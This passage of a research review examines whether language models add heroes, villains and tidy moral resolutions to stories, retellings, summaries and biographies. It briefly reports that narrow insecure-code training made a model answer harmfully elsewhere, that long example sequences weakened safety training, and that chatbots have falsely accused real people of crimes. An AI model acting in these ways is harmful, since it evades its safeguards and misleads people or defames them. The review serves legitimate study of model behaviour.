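For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", with the nationality changed for each country. In most of the American stories, a woman tired of the big city returns to her home town and finds it in trouble. She organises a festival or something similar, the town revives, and she stays.

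The Norwegian stories add fjords and forest spirits but have much the same plot. Rettberg and Wigers point out that Norway's best-known folk tales have almost the opposite plot. Their hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and doesn't return.

In these plots a rescuer saves an endangered community, so they have moral closure by the definition used for the steamer. But they rarely include a punishment, and often nobody has done anything wrong. The trouble may be a drought, or young people losing interest in tradition. When there is an opponent, it tends to be vague, such as a developer who wants to build hotels or a group of "masked individuals" who attack a peace mural.

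The Palestinian stories are a partial exception. In one, soldiers with batons attack a group of young men near an olive grove, and the story ends with the struggle unresolved. In another, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp, but years of murals and peaceful protest lead to a peace agreement and the villagers go home. That story spends more time on hope than on what the soldiers did.

Rettberg and Wigers closely read the stories from four countries and sampled others, but they didn't have coders count heroes or endings. They also ask whether the prompt made the stories so similar. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes their work as a study of one model and one prompt, and cites an exploratory study by Brigham that found recurring names, occupations and themes across five systems.

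In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave newer models even less direction. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model simply to write or tell a story, and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. More than half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

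A lighthouse and a man called Elias are morally neutral details. Hamilton and Mimno counted words, not plots, so their results don't show whether Elias saves anyone. But they show that a model can repeatedly invent the same detail even when it has no moral content. If a model kept giving the steamer's mate the same name, that alone wouldn't suggest that it favours moral stories.

Changing the settings doesn't help much. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories that people and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, wrote from the same 44 prompts. In each comparison, an automatic measure picked which of two stories had a plot more similar to that of a reference story. When the reference story was by a person and the choice was between another person's story and a model's, the measure picked the person's only 30.8% of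 the time. When the reference story was by one of the larger models, the measure picked another story by that model over a different model's story, usually 80 to 90% of the time. On a sample of 100 comparisons, the measure agreed with human judges 82% of the time.

Raising the temperature or telling the models what to avoid did not make their stories much more varied. In a test with real shipwrecks, researchers would therefore learn little more from twenty answers about one ship than from a few. They would learn more by asking about many different ships.

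### Tidy resolutions in newer models

The best evidence about the moral content of current fiction comes from *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a model work out a writing prompt that could have led to each of 10,272 published short stories. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote stories from the same prompts. The stories averaged about 5,000 words.

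Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how openly it states a moral and whether the main character's choices or outside events settle the plot. On a sample of 240 answers, it agreed well with human readers (average kappa 0.84).

Themes and morals were more explicit in the models' stories than in the human ones, and the main character's own choices more often resolved the plot. In a story about a steamer, for example, a model would be more likely than a human writer to have the mate save the passengers himself instead of having a passing ship happen to pick them up. The human stories also presented their main characters' choices as more morally ambiguous.

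Revelations in the human stories also forced the reader to reinterpret earlier scenes more often than in the models' stories. For example, a reader might learn near the end that the brave mate had opened the sea valves himself. Such a twist could change who the hero is, which a tidy, single-track plot does not do.

These results bear more directly on moral storylines than counts of happy endings do, because they concern moral clarity and who brings about the outcome. But a story's stated moral can be that life is unfair, and a main character can resolve the plot by doing something terrible. Russell and colleagues also compared the models with published authors, whose editors may have turned down simpler stories. An ordinary person asked to make up a story on the spot might write a much tidier one than a published author would.

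### Villains who shout instead of scheming

If models tend to invent villains, they might also play them well. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 characters, most of them from published fiction, divided equally among four moral levels. A model received a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to act the part. Other language models then looked for places where the performance didn't fit the character and rated the severity of each from 1 to 5.

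The score for a performance was:

score = 5 − 0.5 × (total severity) − 0.1 × (worst single severity) + 0.15 × (number of turns spoken)

The last term makes up for the fact that longer performances have more room for mistakes.

| Moral level | Example of the type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | A selfless hero | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | A decent person who uses doubtful methods | 3.14 |
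| Egoists | A manipulator who puts himself first | 2.71 |
| Villains | Someone who sets out to harm others | 2.62 |

The largest drop, 0.43 points, is between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. The drop from egoists to outright villains is only another 0.09. Selfishness therefore seems to cause most of the difficulty, with malice adding little.

Yi and colleagues found that models often replace scheming with open aggression. The models did much better with Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive character from *Trainspotting*, than with Kate, the manipulative one from *East of Eden*. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to charm her way into a rival king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1, with step-by-step reasoning on, had her call him an "arrogant fool", and he answered with rage and physical threats. GLM-4.6, which scored highest on villains, wrote a tense conversation in which the two probed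 each other for weaknesses.

Penalties were higher on average for negative traits than for positive ones (3.41 against 3.16), but loyal heroes lost about as many points as manipulative villains (3.43 against 3.39). The raters were also language models, which may be poor judges of deceit if they write it poorly.

Playing an assigned villain is also different from choosing to put one in a story. A writer can introduce a negligent shipowner in one sentence, without giving him a convincing inner life, and a model that turns schemers into brutes has still written villains. The role-play results therefore suggest that models aren't especially good at portraying villains, but they don't show how often models invent them.

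Villains do appear when the prompt calls for them. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, asked GPT-4 Turbo and three other models for short stories in which a given statement was true. Ten of the statements were conspiracy theories. In most of GPT-4 Turbo's stories about these, a secret group spreads a lie and someone exposes it, so the story has both a villain and moral closure. But a conspiracy theory already implies conspirators, and ten prompts is a very small sample. Similarly, Wu and Shi's office experiment found almost no malice until a sentence gave the employee a grudge.

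The fiction therefore gives little support to the claim that models tend to invent villains unprompted. Their default story has a helper and something to save, but the opponent is vague or missing. A question such as "Who was to blame?" could still lead a model to name a culprit, because it works like the conspiracy prompt.

### Comparing models before and after tuning

The habits in models' fiction could come from their original training text, from preference training, or from safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful content. Researchers can't separate these influences by studying finished models, because all of those models have been through every stage.

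*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, saved at successive stages of training. The base version had only learned to predict text. The second had also learned from example answers, the third had then gone through preference training, and the fourth had then been trained with rewards for answers that a program can check.

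Each version continued more than 3,000 stories from *The New Yorker* from four points in each story. A classifier then assigned an emotion to every sentence of the continuations and the original text. The table shows approximate shares of sentences.

| Emotion in the sentence | Base version | Human authors | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 47% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 33% | 21% | 13% |
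| Neutral | 13% | 29% | 45% |

The base version wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the final version wrote less than half as much as they did. Training on text alone therefore seems to have pushed this model towards drama, and later training pushed it below the human level. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the first stage of tuning, so the stories became calmer but not clearly happier.

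Three other model families also wrote calmer fiction after tuning, though the change was less dramatic. On the *New Yorker* stories, their combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 55–68% to 33–39%, slightly below the human level of about 41%. The OLMo model ended at about 20%.

The base model received only the beginning of a story, while the tuned versions also received an instruction to continue it, so part of the first change may come from the instruction. The classifier measured the emotion of sentences, not moral roles, so an argument between two friends can count as conflict even if neither is a villain. Li and colleagues say they can't tell which training data or rewards caused the changes.

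Preference training is one plausible cause, because if raters liked gentle stories slightly better, it would make models more likely to write them. In Thennal D K and Hatzel's comparison of ten models, the least repetitive was a smaller OLMo model that had been trained on example answers but had not yet gone through preference training.

The lighthouse stories also point to the later stages of training. Hamilton and Mimno found the name Elias about 3 times per million words in recent novels and 4 times in fiction from the web text used to train OLMo. It appeared 53 times per million words in the stories used for tuning, but 2,428 times in the models' own stories. The share of stories containing any of the 11 words was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data.

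This is hard to explain by frequency in the training text alone. In the shipwreck calculation, a model described a rescue as often as its training text did. Here, fewer than 4% of the stories used for tuning contained any of the words that came to dominate the output. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models may learn to prefer these stories because they are safe, while many of the others contain adult content or copyrighted characters. They leave testing this idea to later work.

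The evidence that safety training causes the trouble with villains is weaker. Yi and colleagues think it does, because it teaches models to avoid deceit and selfishness. They point to the Claude models, which do well in general rankings but came between 10th and 16th out of 18 on villains. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lowest, and they don't describe either as having especially strong safety training. They also didn't compare any model before and after safety training.

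Rettberg and Wigers think web page filtering and later training both probably made the war stories bland. Developers often remove pages with violent content before training, so even a base model may have learned from a less violent selection of human writing. Running the villain test on OLMo's saved versions would be a useful next step. If the base version played schemers well and a later one didn't, researchers would know at which stage the model lost the ability.

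### Do story roles carry over into ordinary answers?

Rigby and colleagues claim that patterns such as the hero, the villain and the underdog shape models' ordinary answers as well as the fiction users ask for. They argue that most training text comes from people writing to hold a reader's attention, so even essays and news reports contain conflict and resolution. A model that learned these patterns might recast a user's practical problem as a struggle, especially as a conversation grows longer.

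They trace the models' weakness with villains back to human writing, arguing that safety training itself grew out of text in which most characters are helpful and well-meaning. The OLMo comparison fits this poorly, because the version trained only on text wrote far more conflict than human authors did. This suggests that the gentleness came later in training, though it doesn't refute the idea, since a heroic story needs conflict too.

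Other evidence comes from studies of different behaviour. In one, training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In another, a long series of examples within a conversation gradually weakened a model's safety training. These studies show that a habit can spread beyond the task where a model learned it, and that a long conversation can change a model's behaviour, but they don't show that a habit of writing heroes and villains spreads in the same way.

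Rigby and colleagues raise several objections to their own account. Besides citing the effects of preference training, they note that models write working code and solve new mathematical problems, which storytelling habits can hardly explain. Explanatory and technical text may shape ordinary answers more than stories do, and some surprising answers may come from reasoning rather than a borrowed plot. In a study of moral arguments, people could often tell a model's writing from a person's, partly because the model's was more polished. A model that simply copied human storytelling should sound more human.

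The paper says that none of the studies it reviews isolates the effect of story roles in long conversations. It also says its hypothesis would fail if a classifier scored conversations of 20 or more turns for heroes, antagonists and underdogs, and the scores didn't rise as the conversations went on.

They also propose training one copy of a model on texts with classic story arcs and another on equally long texts without them, then comparing the two on unrelated tasks, which could include questions about obscure shipwrecks. If the copy trained on story arcs invented more brave mates and guilty owners, that would be direct evidence that fictional roles can carry over into factual answers.

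## Do summaries and retellings turn a source into a moral story?

A model's summary or retelling of a document should stick to the facts in that document, whereas fiction has no such constraint. Researchers can therefore compare the model's version with the source and see what changed.

Suppose the steamer's file contains a short report: "The owner had put off a repair to the hull, though two engineers doubted that this caused the leak. The mate launched one boat but could not free the other. Eleven people survived." A model retelling it might leave out the engineers' doubts, change "put off" to "refused", or add that the owner went to prison. The changed verb and the added prison term are confabulations, because nothing in the report supports them. Leaving out the doubts is not a confabulation, since every remaining statement matches the report, but it probably does more than the changed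 verb to make the owner look like a villain.

A model writing a single summary has the whole source, like the session with the full file in the shipwreck test, so it has few gaps in the evidence to fill. In a retelling chain, each model sees only the previous version, so once a version omits the engineers, later models can't recover them. If models fill gaps with moral storylines, the habit should be easier to see in longer chains.

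### What ChatGPT kept in 2023

The best-known early chains come from Acerbi and Stubbersfield's *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023). They gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT texts from five earlier experiments on people, asking it to shorten each text and allowing it to omit information. They fed each summary back in with the same prompt, for three steps, and ran every chain five times. Before starting, they registered the prediction that ChatGPT would favour the same kinds of content as people, and the results matched it in all five tests.

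| Test | Example of content that survived better | Example of content that survived less well | Approximate difference in share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | A wife cooks for a dinner party | She goes out for drinks with friends first | 6 points |
| Negative events | A passenger sits near a man with a nasty cold | She gets a move to business class | 12 points |
| Social information | A student has an affair with a professor | The student oversleeps and misses a lecture | 32 points |
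| Threats | A running shoe's strap can cause sprained ankles | The maker analyses how customers run | 52 points |
| Creation myths | The hairs of a man's chin become spiders | Content without a negative, social or biologically odd element | 8 points |

These differences mostly reflect what ChatGPT left out, so they aren't evidence of confabulation. The favoured content also isn't always moral. A badly designed strap is a threat that involves no wrongdoer, and in the threat test ChatGPT was asked to help a friend who wanted to buy the product, so it was sensible to keep the warning. The affair with the professor is closer to a moral storyline. ChatGPT kept gossip of this kind better than other social information, whereas people in the original experiment had kept both equally well.

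Most of the tests used only one story each, so the cause is hard to identify. ChatGPT may have kept the affair because it was gossip, or because more of the plot depended on it than on a missed lecture. Acerbi and Stubbersfield recommend repeating each test with several stories.

In one of their results, ChatGPT did alter the story. The story about the air passenger contains ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could mean he is helping her or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly resolved such details negatively, as people had done. A summary that makes the man a thief invents a villain where an equally simple reading would make him a helper. This is the most direct evidence from a retelling chain of a tendency to introduce wrongdoers, although it comes from five short chains that all started from one story.

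### People invent more than ChatGPT does

If people add more moral content than models do when they retell a story, a model's summary may still be safer than a person's. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) compared human and ChatGPT retellings directly in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*. They gave ChatGPT 116 short stories by ordinary people, each of which three people had already retold in a chain, along with the same instructions those three had received.

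ChatGPT shortened the stories mostly in the first retelling and changed very little after that. People kept shortening them and adding material, with 55 to 60% of the words and concepts new in each retelling. Readers' ratings of the stories' emotions still stayed very stable across both ChatGPT's and people's retellings.

In one of the stories, an old man is lonely because his wife is often away looking after their grandchild. He likes to talk politics with the neighbours, who tell him they have work to do. By the third human retelling, the husband and wife fight over politics, and she prefers to spend her time with the grandson. The retellers invented a quarrel that explains and partly excuses her absence.

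ChatGPT stayed much closer to the source but made a subtler mistake. In the original, the neighbours use work as an excuse because his opinions don't interest them. All three of ChatGPT's retellings present work as the real reason, which makes the neighbours look slightly better. One example can't establish which way such changes tend to go, but it shows that a model can change a story's moral content without adding a character or an event.

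### Where longer chains settle

Three steps may be too few to reveal a weak tendency. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), six models retold 20 texts in chains of 50 steps, with five chains for each combination of model, text and instruction. The models were told either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it.

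To find out where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues compared each text's score at the start with its score at the end. They fitted a straight line:

final score = *a* + *b* × initial score

When *b* lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to one fixed point, *a*/(1 − *b*). The pull towards it is strongest when *b* is close to zero, because the starting text then hardly matters. Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.4, so the fixed point is 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.1 after one chain of 50 steps and 0.34 after a second.

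Rude and abusive language fell fastest, to near zero with every model. Positivity depended more on the instruction. Asking a model to rephrase a text largely preserved the mix of positive and negative texts, while asking it to take inspiration from the text or continue it produced more positive ones. These looser instructions also made the texts converge more strongly on a common end point.

The positive drift doesn't show that the stories gain moral closure. The positivity score comes from a tool that rates the sentiment of the language, and a polite account of a murder can contain no abusive language. A chain of retellings could therefore score well on both positivity and abuse even if the murderer escapes. But the results don't suggest that repeated retelling makes texts angrier, as we might expect if models kept adding people to blame.

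Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. That training strengthened the models' tendency to move away from abusive language but did not clearly change how positive the texts became. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers' selection of training text may already have made the base models fairly positive. The OLMo base model was far from gentle, so the gentler tone probably has different sources in different models.

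### A hundred retellings by a newer model

The most detailed study of the question, *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), used Gemini 3.0 Flash, a small Google model. It passed each text through a chain of 100 steps and repeated every chain 100 times. At each step, a copy of the model with no memory of earlier steps was told to share the important parts with the next AI agent. After step 100, the model was told instead to share the information with a human reader.

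#### What happened to the facts

One source was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. It contained 26 tracked details, including names, sums of money, quotations and expressions of doubt. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) remained after all 100 steps. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps, and the final texts were about 50 words long.

The city's name survived in every chain, the council's name in half of them, and dates and the vote count in about a third. Half of the hedges, phrases such as "likely to increase" that soften a claim, were gone after one step. Quotations and percentages disappeared almost as quickly. Preparing the text for a human reader restored practically nothing.

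Losing the hedges could turn a warning about the budget into a flat prediction. But the chains also dropped the library director's praise for the project and a councilman's objections to it. They kept mainly the place and the plan, which left few people for a reader to admire or blame.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the model deleted details instead of replacing them. The final texts were much shorter than the original and fairly similar to it in meaning, which supports this. However, a list of 26 original details can't show whether a chain added new ones, such as grateful families celebrating the reopening. To measure confabulation, someone would have to check each statement in the final texts against the article.

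#### What happened to doubt and disagreement

In a second experiment, tentative texts became firmer, but overconfident ones became milder. The experiment used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to wildly overconfident. After 100 steps, all ten had moved close to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. An account that calls the owner "undoubtedly guilty" might therefore become milder when retold, while one that calls him "possibly negligent" might become too definite.

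The model preserved disagreement less well. A text on data privacy presented three points of view and stressed that every approach involved trade-offs. The final texts kept an average of only 0.91 of the three views, and 41% no longer mentioned any trade-off. Since the researchers counted a view as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, they may have missed some that the model had reworded.

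When the texts no longer showed who disagreed with whom, they tended to resemble management briefings rather than stories with heroes and villains. The final texts had more numbered lists, instructions and talk of frameworks and principles. On a five-point scale, a language model's rating of how strongly they resembled an analytical framework rose from 1.33 to 3.29, while its rating of how strongly they promoted one position rose only from 1.04 to 1.88.

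The chains didn't consistently favor one side of political arguments either. When a text argued for and against new housing or a controversial campus speaker, the model kept about 19% of the content of the supporting arguments and 20% of the opposing ones. It kept more of the persuasive arguments (25%) than of the weak ones (14%).

#### What happened to anger, fear and disgust

Two further experiments used social media posts about changing jobs. One varied how strongly the writer felt. The intensity rating of the most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale, and that of the next most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50. The chains made these posts calmer but not always happier. The second post began clearly positive, but its average rating for positivity ended slightly below neutral.

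The other experiment includes the material closest to moral content. In all five posts, someone was leaving a job after five years, had accepted a new one and was moving to Seattle. Each post expressed a different emotion: anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope. The angry post described a betrayal and a wish for retribution, and the disgusted post condemned the situation morally. A language model then chose which of the five emotions best described each retelling.

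| Emotion in the original post | Still present after 100 steps | Still present in the version for a human reader | Most common replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% | Hope (55% of the human versions) |
| Anger | 94% | 59% | Hope (37% of the human versions) |
| Joy | 89% | 92% | – |
| Hope | 32% | 24% | Joy (76% of the human versions) |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% | Hope (61% after 100 steps) |

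By the tenth step, only 16% of the texts still expressed disgust. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that simple emotions survive and complex ones don't. This explanation is doubtful, because many psychologists count disgust among the basic emotions, alongside anger and joy. The angry post, which talks of betrayal, stayed angry in 94% of the chains, so the model doesn't remove all blame either.

The model could have produced the shift from disgust to hope by deletion alone, without inventing a happy ending. Without the moral condemnation, the disgusted post describes a person with a new job in a new city, which sounds fairly hopeful. The classification also had no neutral option, so a plain announcement of a move to Seattle had to count as one of the five emotions, and hope was probably the nearest. The formerly disgusted texts ended near the middle of the seven-point scale from negative to positive.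 The paper gives two different averages for that step, 4.09 and 4.93.

The final rewrite, for a human reader, is harder to explain by deletion. The anxious post stayed anxious through 100 rounds of shortening. A single instruction to address a person then raised its average score from 2.55 to 5.14 on the same scale, and most versions became hopeful. The model may have added reassurance that the source didn't support. Ghafouri and Ferrara think training taught the model to treat helpful writing as positive writing, but they didn't test this. Repeating the final step with "AI agent" in place of "human reader" in the instruction would show whether the audience made the difference.

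All these figures describe five invented posts. A hundred runs from one post reliably show how this model handles that post, but not how it would handle other material, such as disgust at a shipowner who sold the lifeboats.

### Why softening counts against a pull towards villains

The model deleted the condemnation from the disgusted post and kept the job and the city. If models had a strong general tendency to cast people as villains, it should have kept the condemnation, which was already in the post. The human version of the angry post also lost its anger in 41% of chains, although the betrayal and the wish for revenge could have begun a satisfying story about justice.

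Less obviously, shortening an account makes it harder to present anyone as a villain. To portray an owner as negligent, an account needs to include what he did and preferably what he knew, and that kind of supporting detail disappears first. A 50-word version of the inquiry into the steamer might keep the ship's name, the port and the number of dead but leave out the postponed repair.

The results are much weaker evidence against the idea that models add heroes, because a softened account can still include a brave mate and a hopeful one can easily include a rescue. The chains also don't test what a model does when someone asks about the missing part. An instruction to share what is important encourages a model to leave things out, while the question "What happened to the steamer?" encourages it to add something. Ghafouri and Ferrara's findings are therefore evidence against a tendency toward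 moral stories so strong that it appears even when a model is condensing a text, but they are compatible with a weaker tendency that appears only when a model has to supply an ending.

The contrast with the 2023 results has several possible explanations. Gemini 3.0 Flash is a much newer model than the ChatGPT of January 2023, and later training may have made it gentler. The instructions also differed, and stories containing both good and bad events aren't much like personal posts with one dominant mood. The length of the chains probably matters least, because both studies found much of the change in the early steps.

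The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem to. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which facts survived, while the emotion experiments measured the tone of the whole text. A summary can keep the warning about sprained ankles and still sound calm. Anxiety, the emotion closest to threat, survived better than any other until the model wrote for a person. Giving the old stories to a current model, with both the old and new instructions, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the instructions' wording.

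### The instruction changes the distortion

There is good evidence that a prompt's wording affects how faithfully models retell a message. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that use language models as stand-ins for people, repeated an earlier experiment in which a message was passed along a chain of 15 steps. The original prompt told each model to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the meaning of the message drifted from the original faster. A third version, which asked for the message to be as inaccurate as possible, did not differ significantly from the neutral prompt without the phrase (p = 0.079), but a result so close to the usual threshold is weak evidence that the two have the same effect.

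Small models can badly distort a text when they repeatedly translate it back and forth. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), models with seven to nine billion parameters translated short English texts into other languages and back, up to 100 times. The texts kept much more of their original content when translated through French than through Thai. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, only about 5% of the factual statements still matched the original after ten rounds.

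In one example, a news item reports that a lorry driver paid a fine after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus has received the fine. After 50 rounds, there is an explosion, and the bus receives compensation because a rock has hit it. Compensating the victim is a sort of deserved outcome, but it came from translation errors that mixed up who did what to whom, turned the wrongdoer into the victim and lost the original punishment. Someone who read only the final text might mistake these accumulated errors for a moral storyline.

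Mohamed and colleagues found that a prompt forbidding the model to add, omit or change any detail preserved more facts than a simple request to translate. Lowering the temperature almost to zero also helped. Accuracy then dropped slightly in the first two rounds and held steady after that.

Rewriting a text for different audiences also loses information. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 BuzzFeed articles in styles such as "Strictly Factual" and "For Teenagers". After each rewrite, a fresh copy of the model used the new version to answer ten questions about the original article, and its accuracy gradually declined.

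The researchers didn't ask the models to make a text more gripping in any of these experiments, but someone preparing a podcast or a museum label naturally might. Giving models more freedom in the inspiration task already strengthened the drift. Models leave out the villains when asked for the important parts of the sinking, but they might bring them back if asked for a moving account.

### Errors in summaries of stories

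Most people read a summary made directly from the source rather than one that has passed through many retellings. To find out what goes wrong in that single step, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit for *STORYSUMM* (2024) and had models from OpenAI and Anthropic write three summaries of each.

The measured error rate depended heavily on who did the checking. Workers from one online marketplace accepted 97% of the summaries as faithful, those from another accepted 64%, and the researchers accepted 45%. The researchers then combined several rounds of checking into final labels, including one round in which GPT-4 suggested errors for people to confirm or reject. Of the 96 summaries, 36 (37.5%) were labeled error-free.

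The easy errors tended to involve central events, while the hard ones were often small details or twists of meaning. In one story, a narrator who can speak with the dead visits the grave of a cruel mother. The mother's voice calls the narrator a brat, and the narrator replies that at least she can't hurt anyone now. Three models' accounts turned this into a pleasant reunion. In two, the narrator finds comfort in speaking to the mother, and the third praises the mother's wit.

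That mistake removes a villain, and so does one in another summary, which describes a man who "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day". In the story, he lures a woman to his home to kill her and eat her heart. Other errors make a character look worse. In a third story, Jane throws some tracking devices out of a car window, but in the summary she forces someone else to do it.

We can't infer a general tendency from a few examples chosen to illustrate errors, especially when the stories are so dark. One of the two forums that supplied them specialises in scary stories. If a mother is already as cruel as she can be, almost any mistake about her will make her seem kinder. A fair test would include as many stories about kind mothers, to see whether models mistakenly make them crueller.

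Subbiah and colleagues also asked the checkers to ignore commentary, such as a closing sentence about the enduring bonds of friendship, although moralising is likely to appear there. This made sense for a study of plot details, but it meant a summary could attach an unsupported moral to a bleak story and still count as faithful.

In an earlier study by the same group, *Reading Subtext* (2024), writers judged summaries of their own unpublished stories. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 each made mistakes in more than half of their summaries, and had particular trouble with meaning that the story only implies. Stories often imply motives, so a writer may show a ship's mate hesitating beside the lifeboat without explaining whether he is afraid or counting the passengers. A model that gives a reason in its summary has to choose one.

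### Errors about motives, causes and endings in novels

A model has more chances to go wrong when it summarizes a longer book. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) split five models' summaries of 26 recent novels into 3,158 claims and had people who had already read each novel check the claims about it. The share of claims that readers judged faithful ranged from 69% for Mixtral, an open model, to 91% for Claude 3 Opus. Many of the rest were partly right, and between 2% and 11% of each model's claims were plainly unfaithful. All these models are at least two and a half years old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the kinds of error are still informative.

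| What the unfaithful claim was about | Share of 205 unfaithful claims |
|---|---|
| The state of a character or relationship | 38.6% |
| An event | 31.5% |
| A cause or effect | 11.2% |
| The book as a whole, such as its structure | 11.2% |
| A character's thoughts or feelings | 7.5% |

Motives don't have their own category. Some fall under thoughts and feelings, and others under states or causes. Even so, the table shows more mistakes about people's situations and relationships than about why things happened.

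A few of the published examples do look like moral storylines. In one summary, a dead writer's mother discovers that another woman has sold her daughter's manuscript, and confronts the woman. The confrontation never happens in the novel, so the model has added a moment of reckoning. Another summary describes a character as torn over whether to face up to his past. The reader objected that he makes no real effort to do so, so the model seems to have added the moral struggle.

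Other examples don't fit this pattern. One summary says a man is under pressure from his father to join the family business, but the father actually bribes people to get him his dream job. That error gives the son a struggle but hides the father's corruption. Another summary replaces a moral reason for suspicion with a technical one. It says a woman's abusive former partner becomes a murder suspect because the killings are meticulous, but in the book he becomes a suspect because he abused her.

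Kim and colleagues found that some models gave endings too much space, including in at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and about 8% of GPT-4 Turbo's, but they did not report a separate error rate for endings. A summary that focuses on the last chapters, where plots usually resolve, could seem more resolved than the book. But both models received very long stretches of text at once, and they may just have made more use of what came last.

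Omissions were about as common as factual mistakes. Depending on the model, readers criticised 52 to 85% of the summaries for leaving out important material and 58 to 85% for getting facts wrong. Between a third and two-thirds of the summaries left out key events. If the missing event is a hero's earlier betrayal or a villain's act of kindness, the summary will be morally simpler than the novel even if everything in it is true.

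Unsupported interpretation was also the main problem outside fiction, in the journalism tasks of the later study *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. However, none of these studies records whether an error makes somebody morally better or worse, or makes an outcome more or less deserved.

A first attempt could use the annotations that Kim and colleagues published, which include readers' reasons for rejecting claims. Suppose 40 of the 205 unfaithful claims make someone look better or worse than in the book. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The coders would also have to record how good or bad each character was in the book, for the same reason that a cruel mother is an unfair test.

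### Claims that become too broad

Researchers have measured the direction of errors more directly in science summaries, where the errors lean toward overly broad conclusions rather than toward heroes and villains. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader than the research supported. For example, "the drug reduced pain in this group of patients" might become "the drug reduces pain".

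Most of the models overgeneralised even when asked to be accurate. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

The original claim about the drug is limited, while the broader version is simpler and would be more useful if it were true. Neither version praises or blames anyone. A preference for clean, quotable conclusions would be enough to explain the error, and it could also make some summaries look moralistic. If a report states that an owner postponed one repair to one ship, a model that overgeneralises might write that he neglected his fleet. This would make him look like a villain, even though the model had only made the claim too broad.

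## Do models invent heroes and villains when they write about real people and events?

When a model writes a biography or a history from memory, it has no source document to keep to, so it could fill any gap in what it has learned with an invented hero, villain or rescue. Researchers have measured how many unsupported statements these answers contain, but they rarely record whether a statement makes anyone look better or worse. Courts, regulators and journalists have documented cases of chatbots accusing real people of crimes. Those cases contain plenty of moral detail, but they are not a fair sample of what models invent.

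### Checking a biography one fact at a time

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the basic method for checking long answers. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a biography of each. Annotators split every biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. Other annotators then marked each fact as supported by Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. The score for one biography is:

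FActScore = supported facts / all facts

A system's overall score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write.

Suppose a model writes, "The mate came from Hull, joined the ship in 1902 and won a medal for saving eleven passengers." That sentence contains four facts: the home town, the year, the medal and the rescue. The score is 50% whether the model invented the medal and the rescue or got the home town and the year wrong. Because the measure gives every fact the same weight, the score doesn't show whether the errors are neutral details or part of a moral storyline.

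| System (2023) | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.5% | 43.4% | 14.1% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 58.3% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
| Perplexity (with web search) | 40.8 | 71.5% | 12.2% | 16.3% |

ChatGPT's average biography therefore had about 11 unsupported facts. Most of its irrelevant facts depended on an earlier statement that was itself unsupported.

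Accuracy fell sharply for little-known people. ChatGPT scored 80% for the people who appeared most often in training text and 16% for those who appeared least. Perplexity's score fell by about half, even though it could look people up. Some of this drop may come from checking statements against Wikipedia, which probably has less information about obscure people, so true statements about them are more likely to count as unsupported.

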